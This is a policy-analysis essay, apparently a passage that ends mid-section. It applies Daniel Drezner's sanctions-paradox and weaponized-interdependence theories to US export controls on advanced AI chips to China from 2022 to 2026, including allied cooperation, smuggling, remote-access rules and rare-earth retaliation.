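# Daniel Drezner on chip export controls and weaponized interdependence

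## Drezner's account of sanctions and weaponized interdependence

Daniel W. Drezner is a political scientist at the Fletcher School of Tufts University who has written on economic sanctions since the 1990s. In an early book, he examined why governments so often sanction the countries least likely to give way. In 2021 he and the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a book on how states use their position in global economic networks to gain power over others. Both books offer a way of judging the export controls (rules that forbid a sale abroad without a government licence) that the United States has used since October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips, though neither book deals with those controls.

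Drezner uses "economic statecraft" to mean the use of any economic means, rewards as well as punishments, for foreign-policy ends. Economic coercion is narrower. A "sender" threatens or imposes economic harm on a "target" and attaches a demand, and the target can end the harm by complying. Some sanctions instead aim at denial, where the sender withholds a good so that the target cannot use it, whether or not the target changes its policy. In the podcast interview *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool*, Drezner (2024) gave two examples of sanctions with no real demand behind them, the Cold War embargo on technology exports to the Soviet Union and the chip controls on China. Most of his theory concerns coercion, so it needs some adjustment to apply to chips.

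### The sanctions paradox

In the 1990s most scholars and officials held that sanctions do not work. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, opened with two cases that the usual explanations struggle to account for, because modest pressure on an ally achieved more than severe pressure on an adversary. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. All the major trading partners cooperated, the sanctions cost Iraq roughly half of its pre-war national product, and they were backed by the threat of war. Iraq still gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a US-led coalition retook it by force. A year later the United States, acting alone and without threatening war, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused the freeze and lost the June 1992 election,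 a defeat that officials in both countries attributed to his refusal. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms.

Drezner's explanation is based on conflict expectations, meaning how much two states expect to quarrel again. A target compares the harm from the sanctions with the harm from conceding, but it also considers how giving in now would affect it in the next dispute. The concession may give the sender something it can use later, and the sender also learns that this target gives way under pressure. A rival has to take these risks into account, while an ally expects few such disputes and can mostly ignore them.

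This example illustrates the mechanism with numbers that are not Drezner's. Suppose the target would lose 10 under sanctions and 6 by conceding. If it considered only the present dispute, it would concede, whether it was an ally or a rival. But the target also expects that conceding now will lead to losses in later disputes, of 1 for an ally and 8 for a rival. An ally still concedes, because its total loss from conceding is 7, less than the 10 it would lose under sanctions. A rival resists, because its total loss from conceding is 14. The rival would still resist if the sender tightened the sanctions until they inflicted a loss of 12.

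The rival would concede, however, if sanctions made it lose 15. It might also concede to a smaller demand. If half the concession brings half the future loss, it loses 3 now and 4 later, and that total of 7 is again less than the 10 it would lose from the original sanctions. Drezner claims only that rivals concede less than allies do, not that they never concede.

Conflict expectations have the opposite effect on the sender. A government that expects more conflict with a rival cares about relative losses, so it will accept a deadlock that hurts the rival only slightly more than itself. Against an ally, it avoids sanctions unless they would hurt it little and the ally a great deal. Drezner set out the combinations as follows.

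| | Few future disputes expected (allies) | Many future disputes expected (rivals) |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions hurt the target far more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Sanctions hurt the target only a little more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

The paradox of the title is therefore that governments are most willing to use sanctions where they will achieve least. This also helps explain why sanctions had such a poor reputation. Scholars had built their theories on famous cases, which were mostly between adversaries, while quiet successes against allies drew less attention. In a database of 116 cases compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, more than 35 percent counted as successes even on the strictest definition. In 2024 Drezner still put the success rate in most data sets at about a third.

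The evidence for the theory is fairly good, at least for the twentieth century. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, had already stated the argument as a formal game and reported strong statistical support. The book added something close to a natural experiment. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia made much the same demands of fourteen new neighbours, and the friendly ones conceded far more than the hostile ones. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, judged that the model explained those concessions quite well. In another comparison, South Korea gave up its nuclear programme in the 1970s under American economic pressure, while North Korea in the 1990s would not meet Washington's demands without inducements.

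The weak point in Drezner's account is how he measured conflict expectations. He used alliance as a proxy, and he admitted that when two states are neither allies nor enduring rivals, a researcher can end up choosing the label to fit the outcome. This is less of a problem for the United States and China. In 1999 he had already listed China, along with North Korea and Cuba, among the countries that see the United States as a threat and so will not make the concessions to it that Japan or South Korea would.

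### From pairs of states to networks

The 1999 theory is about two states facing each other. Farrell and Newman's 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* shifted attention to the networks through which money, information and goods travel. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argued that most ties end up concentrated in a few hubs, whereas liberal theorists had expected globalization to spread them widely and leave states dependent on one another in roughly equal measure. Newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, partly because many services become more useful as more people use them, and partly because routing everything through a centre is cheaper. Most of the hubs are in the United States and other rich countries.

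SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international transfers, is the standard example. A challenger would have to offer a better system and persuade many banks to switch together.

In weaponized interdependence, an actor uses its position in such a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it. Farrell and Newman described two ways of doing this. The panopticon effect is an actor's power to gather information on others whose traffic passes through a hub it controls. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can watch the occupants. The chokepoint effect is an actor's power to cut others off from the network by controlling a hub they cannot do without.

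To exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman found that in financial messaging, the United States and its allies together had what they needed both to collect information and to shut other countries out. On the internet, the United States could collect information without anyone's consent but lacked the domestic institutions to shut other countries out.

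Controlling a network hub gives a country wider reach than being another country's sole supplier. A country that buys all its gas from one neighbour is vulnerable to that neighbour, but a second supplier largely solves the problem. By contrast, Washington can put pressure on two foreign firms that do no business with Americans if the payment between them runs through an institution that must obey American law. The two firms cannot easily leave the network by themselves, because an alternative is of little use until others have joined it.

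Farrell and Newman also limited the idea to exclude commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. Their detailed evidence came from finance and the internet, and they had only anecdotes for global supply chains.

Drezner, Farrell and Newman (2021) brought in other scholars for *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* to find out how widely the concept applies. The book reprints the 2019 article alongside two more chapters of theory, then covers finance, internet platforms and fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, and energy, including the Russian gas company Gazprom. A part on state-run networks covers fighter aircraft programmes and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure lending abroad. The last part covers responses, including American grand strategy, the screening of foreign investment and the options open to poorer countries. None of the seventeen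 chapters is devoted to chips, though Adam Segal's, on the Chinese telecom firm Huawei and 5G, probably comes closest.

Nathaniel Ewing, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, thought finance was by far the clearest case of weaponized interdependence and that several of the others were forced to fit the concept. His criticism matters for applying the concept to chips, because a chip reaches its buyer through a chain of manufacturers, which is rather different from a payment system.

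In his introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner explained why a cautious government would let its banks and firms join a network that exposes them in this way. The first reason he gave was that the network's benefits grow with use. Each new member makes the network more valuable to the rest, so it spreads quickly, and this growth also makes leaving harder.

Drezner also suggested that the actors at the centre of a network often fail to see the power their position gives them. The United States sat at the middle of world capital markets long before it made much use of financial sanctions. Treasury officials resisted the first steps as counterproductive and were later surprised by how potent the sanctions were. In the meantime, their restraint reassured others, who kept joining the network. Drezner thought this lack of awareness might even be necessary for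 such networks to arise.

Others were also less wary of joining because firms and non-profit bodies, often from outside the United States, built many of the networks. A private messaging service arouses less suspicion than a pipeline owned by Gazprom. Drezner observed that in energy and transport, where governments have been more involved, others have joined more warily and weaponization has seldom succeeded. He also expected disruptive innovation to make a hub fragile and very large fixed costs to protect it.

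### Why a hub brings more coercion but no more success

Drezner drew on the older research for four conditions that make ordinary sanctions more likely to work: the demands are clear, other countries support the sanctions, no "black knight" (a third country that helps the target withstand the pressure) steps in, and the sender and target expect little future conflict.

The first condition requires the target to know what would satisfy the sender and to be able to do it. The target must also believe that the sanctions will end if it complies, so the sender needs a credible promise as well as a credible threat. The next two conditions affect whether the target can trade elsewhere. Broad support for the sanctions leaves it fewer places to buy and sell, while a black knight gives it another, as China has done for Russia since the invasion of Ukraine.

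Drezner treats these as odds, and in the 2024 interview he compared them to batting averages. His list has also changed, though clear demands and low conflict expectations appear in every version. In that interview, pain for the target's elite replaced black knights. *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (Drezner 2026), a set of lecture slides, lists five conditions, including both of those, and replaces multilateral support with institutional support. The need for allies is slightly at odds with the 1999 book, where he pointed out that many successful sanctions had involved no multilateral cooperation.

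The two conditions about escape routes matter less to a state that controls a hub. It can act alone, so it has less need of allies. It also has less to fear from black knights, because nobody can easily build a competing network from scratch. Drezner described Russian, Chinese and European efforts to move away from the dollar as "fitful at best and feeble at worst". Controlling a hub also cuts the sender's own costs, which makes it more willing to coerce allies as well as enemies.

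Drezner had explained part of the mechanism the year before in a Vital Interests interview, *The Impact of Sanctions* (2020). When a trade embargo forbids ordinary business, traders look for ways around it. Banks, however, tend to drop more customers than the rules require because they fear losing access to dollars, so the sanctions do more damage than the government's order alone would.

None of this makes a vague demand clearer or a rival less afraid of future disputes. Drezner therefore concluded that weaponized interdependence makes coercion more frequent but does little to change what makes it succeed. He noted that the Trump administration's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had brought no concessions, while its secondary sanctions (penalties on outsiders who deal with the target) had worked against European allies, the same pattern he had described in 1999. In a footnote, he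 allowed one possible exception, that the panopticon effect might help a sender aim its pressure better.

The conclusion is plausible, but it is not quite what his table implies. If a hub makes sanctions hurt the target more and the sender less, rivals should move from minor concessions to moderate ones. Drezner partly conceded this in 2020, when he said his theory implies that more damaging sanctions should extract more, but that he did not think the pattern of concessions had changed. His model allows an explanation that he does not spell out. When sanctions hurt the sender less, governments also try them in hopeless cases, and the added failures could cancel out the gains. The campaigns against Iran and Venezuela do not settle the matter, because by his own reading they aimed at regime change, and no government will bargain over its own removal. They would probably have failed with or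 without a hub.

Hubs can explain only part of the rise in new sanctions. Drezner cited an average of about 13.5 a year between 1945 and 1990 and more than 53 a year between 1990 and 2005. But he dates the American turn to financial statecraft to the late 1990s and says it accelerated after September 2001, so the end of the Cold War must account for a good deal of the increase.

Drezner sets different requirements for denial. The sender has no demand to make clear, so the target has no concession to fear, though Drezner does not draw that inference. Success depends on whether the target can obtain the good elsewhere or make a substitute. Multilateral cooperation, which is only a bonus in financial coercion, becomes necessary. Private firms have mixed motives because the sender has outlawed sales they would otherwise make, and strains develop within the coalition. Drezner concluded in January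 2026 that denial is rarely possible. He made a partial exception for goods with monopoly suppliers, giving high-tech military goods as an example.

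## How the US chip controls work, measured against his conditions

Advanced AI chips come close to Drezner's exception for goods with monopoly suppliers, because at several stages of production only a handful of companies can do the work. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, and both it and its main rival, AMD, are American. Both companies design their chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States or from the German-owned Siemens EDA.

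Nvidia and AMD send their chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the leading contract manufacturer, rather than making the chips themselves. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only three firms make much of it. *Where the Chips Fall*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, puts their 2023 market shares at 53 percent for SK Hynix and 38 percent for Samsung, both South Korean, and 9 percent for the American firm Micron.

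TSMC in turn relies on machines it cannot build itself. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. These machines produce their light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second, according to a description quoted in Farrell (2026), *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make the machines for many of the other steps.

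The United States makes few of the finished chips, but American software and machines are used to make nearly all of them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, so TSMC may need a licence from Washington to sell a Chinese customer a chip that has never been in the United States. A foreign company that ignores the rule risks losing the American tools and servicing its factories depend on.

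### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The stated aim was to limit China's ability to obtain such chips, make them and build supercomputers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking a month earlier, saying that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

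The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing power. BIS calculates the score by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The second threshold was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second, which the A100 just reached. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

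The rule at first covered only chips that reached both the processing-power and interconnect-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could sell China the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a slower interconnect of 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and began restricting chips with processing-power scores as low as 1,600 if they packed that power into a small area. To prevent resale, it extended the restrictions to 43 more countries.

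In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines. It also put 140 more companies on its Entity List of foreign firms that nobody may supply with US technology without a licence.

The second Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the rules. It inherited the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip sales to 120 countries, including Israel and India, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the controls. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce that rule. In April the administration had blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The H20 had about 15 percent of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, but its memory was faster, which helps a great deal in running a trained model.

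That ban lasted only a few months. By August the administration had agreed to license the H20 and similar AMD chips, and Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales (CSIS, *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*). The consultancy Rhodium Group wrote in *Back to the Future* that this looked like an attempt to return to the policy before October 2022, with China buying American chips and staying dependent on them. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Fortune (2025) that the backlash would probably discourage any further weakening. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

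BIS wrote the H200 decision into its rules on 13 January 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explained that BIS had previously refused such licences by default and now considers each application on its merits. The US government takes 25 percent of the proceeds, and Nvidia may sell China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers.

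The most recent rule concerns chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later, and BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the details. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing power, on BIS's usual score, to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the chips across several buildings.

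Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Concessions or denial

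Drezner's first condition is a clear demand, and the United States attached none to the 2022 controls. Sullivan wanted the largest possible American lead, and Beijing could hardly have satisfied him without halting its own progress.

Under Trump, the controls have come closer to coercion. His administration has used them as leverage in trade talks, according to The Wire China, and Sullivan told the magazine that they "should not be up for negotiation". One such exchange involved Chinese rare earths. But the published terms for the H20 and H200 mainly bind Nvidia and AMD, which pay for the right to sell, and do not require China to change any policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the H20 deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee". The deal probably also weakens any later demand on China, though Drezner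 has not made this argument. If Washington lifts a ban in return for payment from an American company, Beijing has little reason to believe that the next ban depends on its own behaviour.

High conflict expectations make concessions even less likely. They are also consistent with Sullivan's concern about the size of the American lead, since a lead is relative.

The theory may also explain why Beijing showed so little enthusiasm when American chips came back on sale. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, noted in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the Chinese authorities discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips and launched a $47 billion fund for the domestic industry in May 2024. A government that expects further disputes has reason to refuse relief that would leave it dependent on a rival. This reasoning extends Drezner's argument, and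 a simpler explanation is that China wants customers for its own chipmakers. It set up the first of these funds in 2014, eight years before the controls.

Judged as coercion, the controls appear to have failed, as Drezner's theory would predict. But the theory is about winning concessions, and the controls are mainly meant to limit China's compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). They succeed to the extent that China has less compute than it would have had without them, so its refusal to concede does not by itself show that they have failed.

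Defenders of the controls still have a hard case to make, because denial is difficult to measure. Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls, and the goal of "as large a lead as possible" doesn't specify how large a lead is enough. More than three years after the first rule, the Institute for Security and Technology was still asking what end state the government wanted and how it should measure success.

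Denial and coercion also interfere with each other. A government that offers chips in a negotiation has to be willing to sell them, and each sale weakens the denial. The Center for a New American Security's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued that by cutting China off immediately, the United States was giving up long-term leverage over Chinese AI and speeding China's drive to make its own chips. This argument is persuasive only if China would otherwise have stayed dependent for many years, and high conflict expectations are a reason to doubt that.

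### Allied support and the comparison with the dollar

Denial requires cooperation from every ally that also sells the good, but in October 2022 the United States acted alone. Applied Materials and Lam Research had to stop shipping certain machines to China, yet an analysis in Lawfare estimated that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International could produce substitutes within months. Without Dutch and Japanese controls, Chinese factories might have had equivalent tools as early as 2023.

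Sarah Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease based a wider objection on this in *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They argued that companies can reorganize a supply chain much more easily than they can abandon the dollar, in response to the many commentators who were describing the chip controls as weaponized interdependence and comparing them to financial sanctions. When American toolmakers leave China, foreign competitors can take over their customers. Each use of the foreign direct product rule gives those competitors a further incentive to remove American technology from their machines, because the rule doesn't cover machines without it.

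They worried that, in practice, the comparison with the dollar would make officials overconfident about acting alone. They did not oppose controls as such. Kilcrease had argued for targeted controls in another 2023 article and treated cooperation with allies as vital to them. She revisited that article in *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease 2025).

Drezner called the critique "spot on" in a January 2023 newsletter post, *The Biden Administration Attempts to Square the Circle on Export Controls*. He was generally sceptical of Biden's foreign economic policy, but he thought the new approach to China made sense "from a realpolitik perspective" and that the question was whether the administration could carry it out competently. He said trade disputes with allies were making that harder. If the Dutch and Japanese joined, he thought the controls would "undeniably" have more staying power.

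In March 2023 the Netherlands joined the US controls by agreeing to restrict its most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, and Japan adopted matching controls. At the end of 2024, CSIS still regarded wider cooperation as decisive for the controls and warned that aggressive American tariffs could put that cooperation at risk.

The best reply to Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease is that their argument about particular tools does not extend easily to the whole supply chain. In *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (2023), Drezner's co-editors Farrell and Newman cited Kevin Wolf, a former head of the US export-control system, who said that foreign dependence on American equipment brought every such chip "on the planet" under US control. A Japanese firm might copy one American machine in months, but a supply chain free of American technology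 would also need new design software, other machines and replacements for the American parts in ASML's equipment. Drezner suggested in 2021 that very large fixed costs protect a hub, and few industries have larger fixed costs than chipmaking.

The reply makes a strong case about how long the chokepoint might last, but a difference between chips and payments supports the critics. Unlike a new payment network, a Chinese lithography machine would be useful to China even if no other country adopted it, so the chokepoint lasts only as long as the engineering gap does.

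The gap has already narrowed in places. In September 2023 the Chinese telecom firm Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, well beyond the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the US controls were supposed to hold China (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, made the processor without EUV machines. It used DUV machines to build up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures, a method TSMC had once used.

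Chips are probably best described as a chokepoint that the United States controls jointly with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. If so, they are a weaker case of weaponized interdependence than the dollar, and Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease are right on the main practical point. This joint control can also be compared with CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their technology embargo on the Soviet bloc. As its title suggests, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that controls on China are harder than CoCom's were.

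### Smugglers, data centres and black knights

No foreign government has acted as a black knight for China on the scale that China has for Russia. A country would need its own supply of advanced chips to do so, but *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal note on the 2022 rule, observed that every high-end chip in the world had some direct or indirect connection to the United States. The help China has received has come mostly from companies seeking profit.

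Some of them broke the law. Harithas and Schumacher cited press investigations that had uncovered smuggling orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers. Others exploited the wording of the rules. SMIC had one factory for advanced chips and another for older types, which suppliers could still equip. An overhead track carried silicon wafers between the two, so in effect they were a single factory. Since December 2024 BIS has required suppliers to check for such connections.

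Renting chips abroad was harder to stop, because the chips stayed outside China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A company that sells such access partly fills the role of a black knight for China, even if its host government doesn't want to help Beijing.

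The US government has sometimes weakened its own controls by approving sales. On 24 November 2026, Drezner (2026) noted in *The Beclowning of American Elites* that the Commerce Department had approved sales of high-end Nvidia chips to Megaspeed earlier in the year, although the firm was suspected of smuggling chips into China. The department had only just added Megaspeed to the Entity List. He added that the administration had approved sales to Chinese firms of "dubious provenance". His four conditions don't cover this problem, because they assume that the sender wants its own sanctions to hold.

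Mueller argues that chokepoints on compute cannot work unless the government keeps extending the controls to more of the digital economy. That fits the past four years, in which BIS began with chips and machines, moved on to memory and has now reached rented computing time. But whether the controls are failing depends on how much compute gets through. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that they are working, because China faces a large shortfall in compute and Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. McGuire has a stake in the policy's reputation, but a count of chips is at least the right kind of evidence for judging a policy meant to deny China compute.

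## What the controls cost: overuse, allies and Chinese retaliation

Even if the controls keep a good deal of compute out of China, they hurt the United States and its allies. Drezner warned of most of these harms before the controls existed. He set out his forecasts in a Washington Post column, *The uses and abuses of weaponized interdependence in 2021*, on 2 March 2021, the day *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* came out (Drezner 2021).

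As in the book, he expected coercion to become more frequent, including against allies, but no more successful. Great powers tend to overuse a newly found form of coercion until it stops working, and they mostly aim it at one another, which he thought would accomplish little "regardless of the economic costs". He also predicted that people would use the term "weaponized interdependence" carelessly, and told readers to be very wary when someone at a Washington think tank accused another country of it. He thought the United States would have to learn to defend itself, and that it was out of practice against rivals of its own size.

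The forecast about the term soon came true. In his history of the chip industry, Chris Miller quoted an American official saying "weaponized interdependence, it's a beautiful thing". Drezner repeated the remark in *The Dangers of Misunderstanding Economic Interdependence*, an essay also published in the Cato Institute's *Defending Globalization* (2024). He conceded that export controls might extend the American lead over China, and that earlier controls on Huawei had seriously hurt its smartphone business. But he judged the broad controls of October 2022 "less likely to succeed".

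### A list that keeps growing

Drezner first documented overuse in financial sanctions. In *The United States of Sanctions* (Drezner 2021), he reported that Washington had sanctioned about 500 people, firms and other entities a year in Barack Obama's first term, a figure that nearly doubled under Donald Trump. He argued that sanctions accumulate because presidents like to impose them but look weak when they lift them.

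In a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay on how everything became national security, Drezner argued that Washington's list of threats also grows more easily than it shrinks. Voters are more forgiving of officials who exaggerate a danger than of those who dismiss one that turns out to be real, and agencies defend any label that protects their budgets. He expected policymakers to "obsess about artificial intelligence" for the rest of the decade, as they had about semiconductors.

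The chip controls have grown in a similar way. Sullivan promised "a high fence" around "a small yard", meaning tight restrictions on a few militarily important technologies. In October 2023 BIS added several dozen chipmaking technologies and materials to the list, and in December 2024 it added software tools and 24 more types of machine. The second Trump administration put another eighty Chinese firms on the Entity List in its first months. A former Biden official told the Dartmouth political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard."

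Lind and Mastanduno expected as much from the history of CoCom. Their *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from the Cold War embargo: controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect; the target obtains much of the technology anyway; and the effort sets allies against one another. Mastanduno had also written the 2021 book's chapter on when the United States is likely to exploit its position in a network.

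They traced CoCom's expansion to several pressures that have since returned. Civilian technology became harder to separate from military technology, and in the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Washington also used the controls to punish Soviet conduct unrelated to the technology. The nearest recent parallel came in 2023, when the Commerce Department added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List after a Chinese spy balloon flew over the United States. Members of Congress also gain by accusing whichever administration is in office of being soft.

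Defenders of the controls can answer that most of the expansion closed loopholes. Miller and Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, described the regime as "tough rules—but leaky enforcement", which suggests the remedy is better policing. The loophole argument fits the October 2023 chip thresholds and the 2024 guidelines for cloud companies to report their foreign customers, neither of which gave the controls a new purpose, but it doesn't fit the balloon listings. Overuse and leaky enforcement are also connected, because a longer list gives the same officials more licence applications to judge.

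CoCom's record is also better than the lessons suggest. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno stress how much the lead shrank, but even a four-year lead would presumably have satisfied Sullivan. Drezner, too, wrote in 2021 that the early Cold War embargo "succeeded as an act of containment".

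Their argument is stronger on the differences between the two targets. Soviet factories made poor use of the technology they stole, because managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Chinese companies compete for customers and have absorbed foreign technology well enough to supply about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. A leak of the same size therefore helps China more than it helped the Soviet Union.

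### Lost sales and research money

A chip company pays for research years before it sells the product, so sales in China help finance the next design. If controls end those sales, the company loses that revenue and its Chinese customers have a reason to finance a competitor. Rhodium Group wrote that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

Drezner cites the satellite industry as a warning. In 1999 Washington, worried about technology leaking to China, stopped American firms from providing satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. China turned to suppliers in France, Russia, Britain and Ukraine. According to Drezner, the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 percent to 25 percent within six years. Lind and Mastanduno give a smaller drop in world market share, from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. The two sets of figures probably measure different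 things, and neither shows how much of the fall the controls caused. Drezner acknowledged that Washington had won more allied support on chips than it had on satellites, but added that China was also in a stronger position to compete.

After the first controls, Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for 2023 and 2024. When the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia announced a charge of about $5.5 billion, as the blog post *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?* noted. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, so it could not easily sell the stock elsewhere. The loss came from an abrupt change in the rules, and an equally strict but stable policy would have avoided much of it.

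Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues more broadly that erratic, deal-driven controls make it harder for firms to plan their research spending. Lind made a related complaint about the agreement to share H20 revenue with the government, telling Fortune that decisions based on "political whim" were "ruinous for a functioning export control regime".

Defenders of the controls have a good reply on lost sales, at least for Nvidia. If the company can sell every advanced chip it has made, a chip that China doesn't buy goes to someone else. CSIS's *Export Controls* reported that some analysts worried that making H200s for China would take manufacturing capacity from American customers. On that view, the controls increase American compute as well as reducing China's, and Nvidia is profitable enough to pay for its research without Chinese money. The reply is weaker for Applied Materials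 or Lam Research, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy their machines may buy from a foreign competitor or help a Chinese one improve.

### Controls that reach allied companies

Under the foreign direct product rule, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies can lose sales because of a decision in Washington. By Rhodium Group's reading, the December 2024 version lets the United States claim authority over a controlled tool if the foreign plant that made it contains a single American chip. Drezner forecast this pressure on allies in 2021. The rule also gives foreign companies an incentive to avoid American parts, as Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease feared.

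A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had limited its exports only "under significant duress", with the threat of extraterritorial rules in the background. Japan balked when Washington wanted to add chemicals to the controls. The chairman of SK Hynix said his company could not recover from giving up the Chinese market. The Biden administration let SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC keep sending some restricted technology to their own factories in China, which eased relations with South Korea and Taiwan but somewhat weakened the effort to deny China the technology.

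During the Cold War such disputes could get much worse. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts despite the embargo. Lind and Mastanduno think today's conditions are even less favourable for allied cooperation. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of the allies' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands.

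Defenders of the controls can point out that the Dutch and Japanese joined them, and that no ally has defied Washington over chips as openly as the Europeans did over the pipeline. To address the strain on allies, Drezner proposed a permanent institution in *The United States of Sanctions*. It would be a modern CoCom, starting with the G7 countries, partly because a president would find it harder to reverse a shared policy alone.

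Lind and Mastanduno advised against a similar proposal by Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein. They feared that a formal body would force governments to choose between Washington and Beijing, and that some would refuse to join. But part of their evidence supports Drezner. Washington announced its restrictions before its partners did, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile chips, chemicals and DUV machines. A common body could have announced everything at once. The American reversals on the H20 and H200 have also made his argument stronger than it was in 2021. However, an administration that wants to trade chips for other things has little reason to set up a committee that would stop it.

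### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

China's most effective retaliation has been to restrict mineral exports. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which manufacturers use in the magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply.

China had used its position in rare earths before. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and China withheld rare earths from Japanese buyers. Japan released the captain. In his 2021 introduction, Drezner counted this among the rare cases in which China appeared to have used its leverage successfully, but judged that doing so weakened that leverage in the long term. He relied on research by Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, who treated the episode as a case of market adjustment. A cutoff raises prices and alarms buyers, who then use less of the material and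 look for other suppliers, so the next cutoff should do less harm.

The next big test came in 2025. *China's Long Economic War* (Liu 2025) traces China's retaliation from December 2024, when Beijing immediately responded to the Biden administration's new chip restrictions by banning exports of several metals to the United States. In April 2025 Beijing imposed controls on seven rare earths. In October, after Washington extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries, China added five more rare earths and a range of processing technologies.

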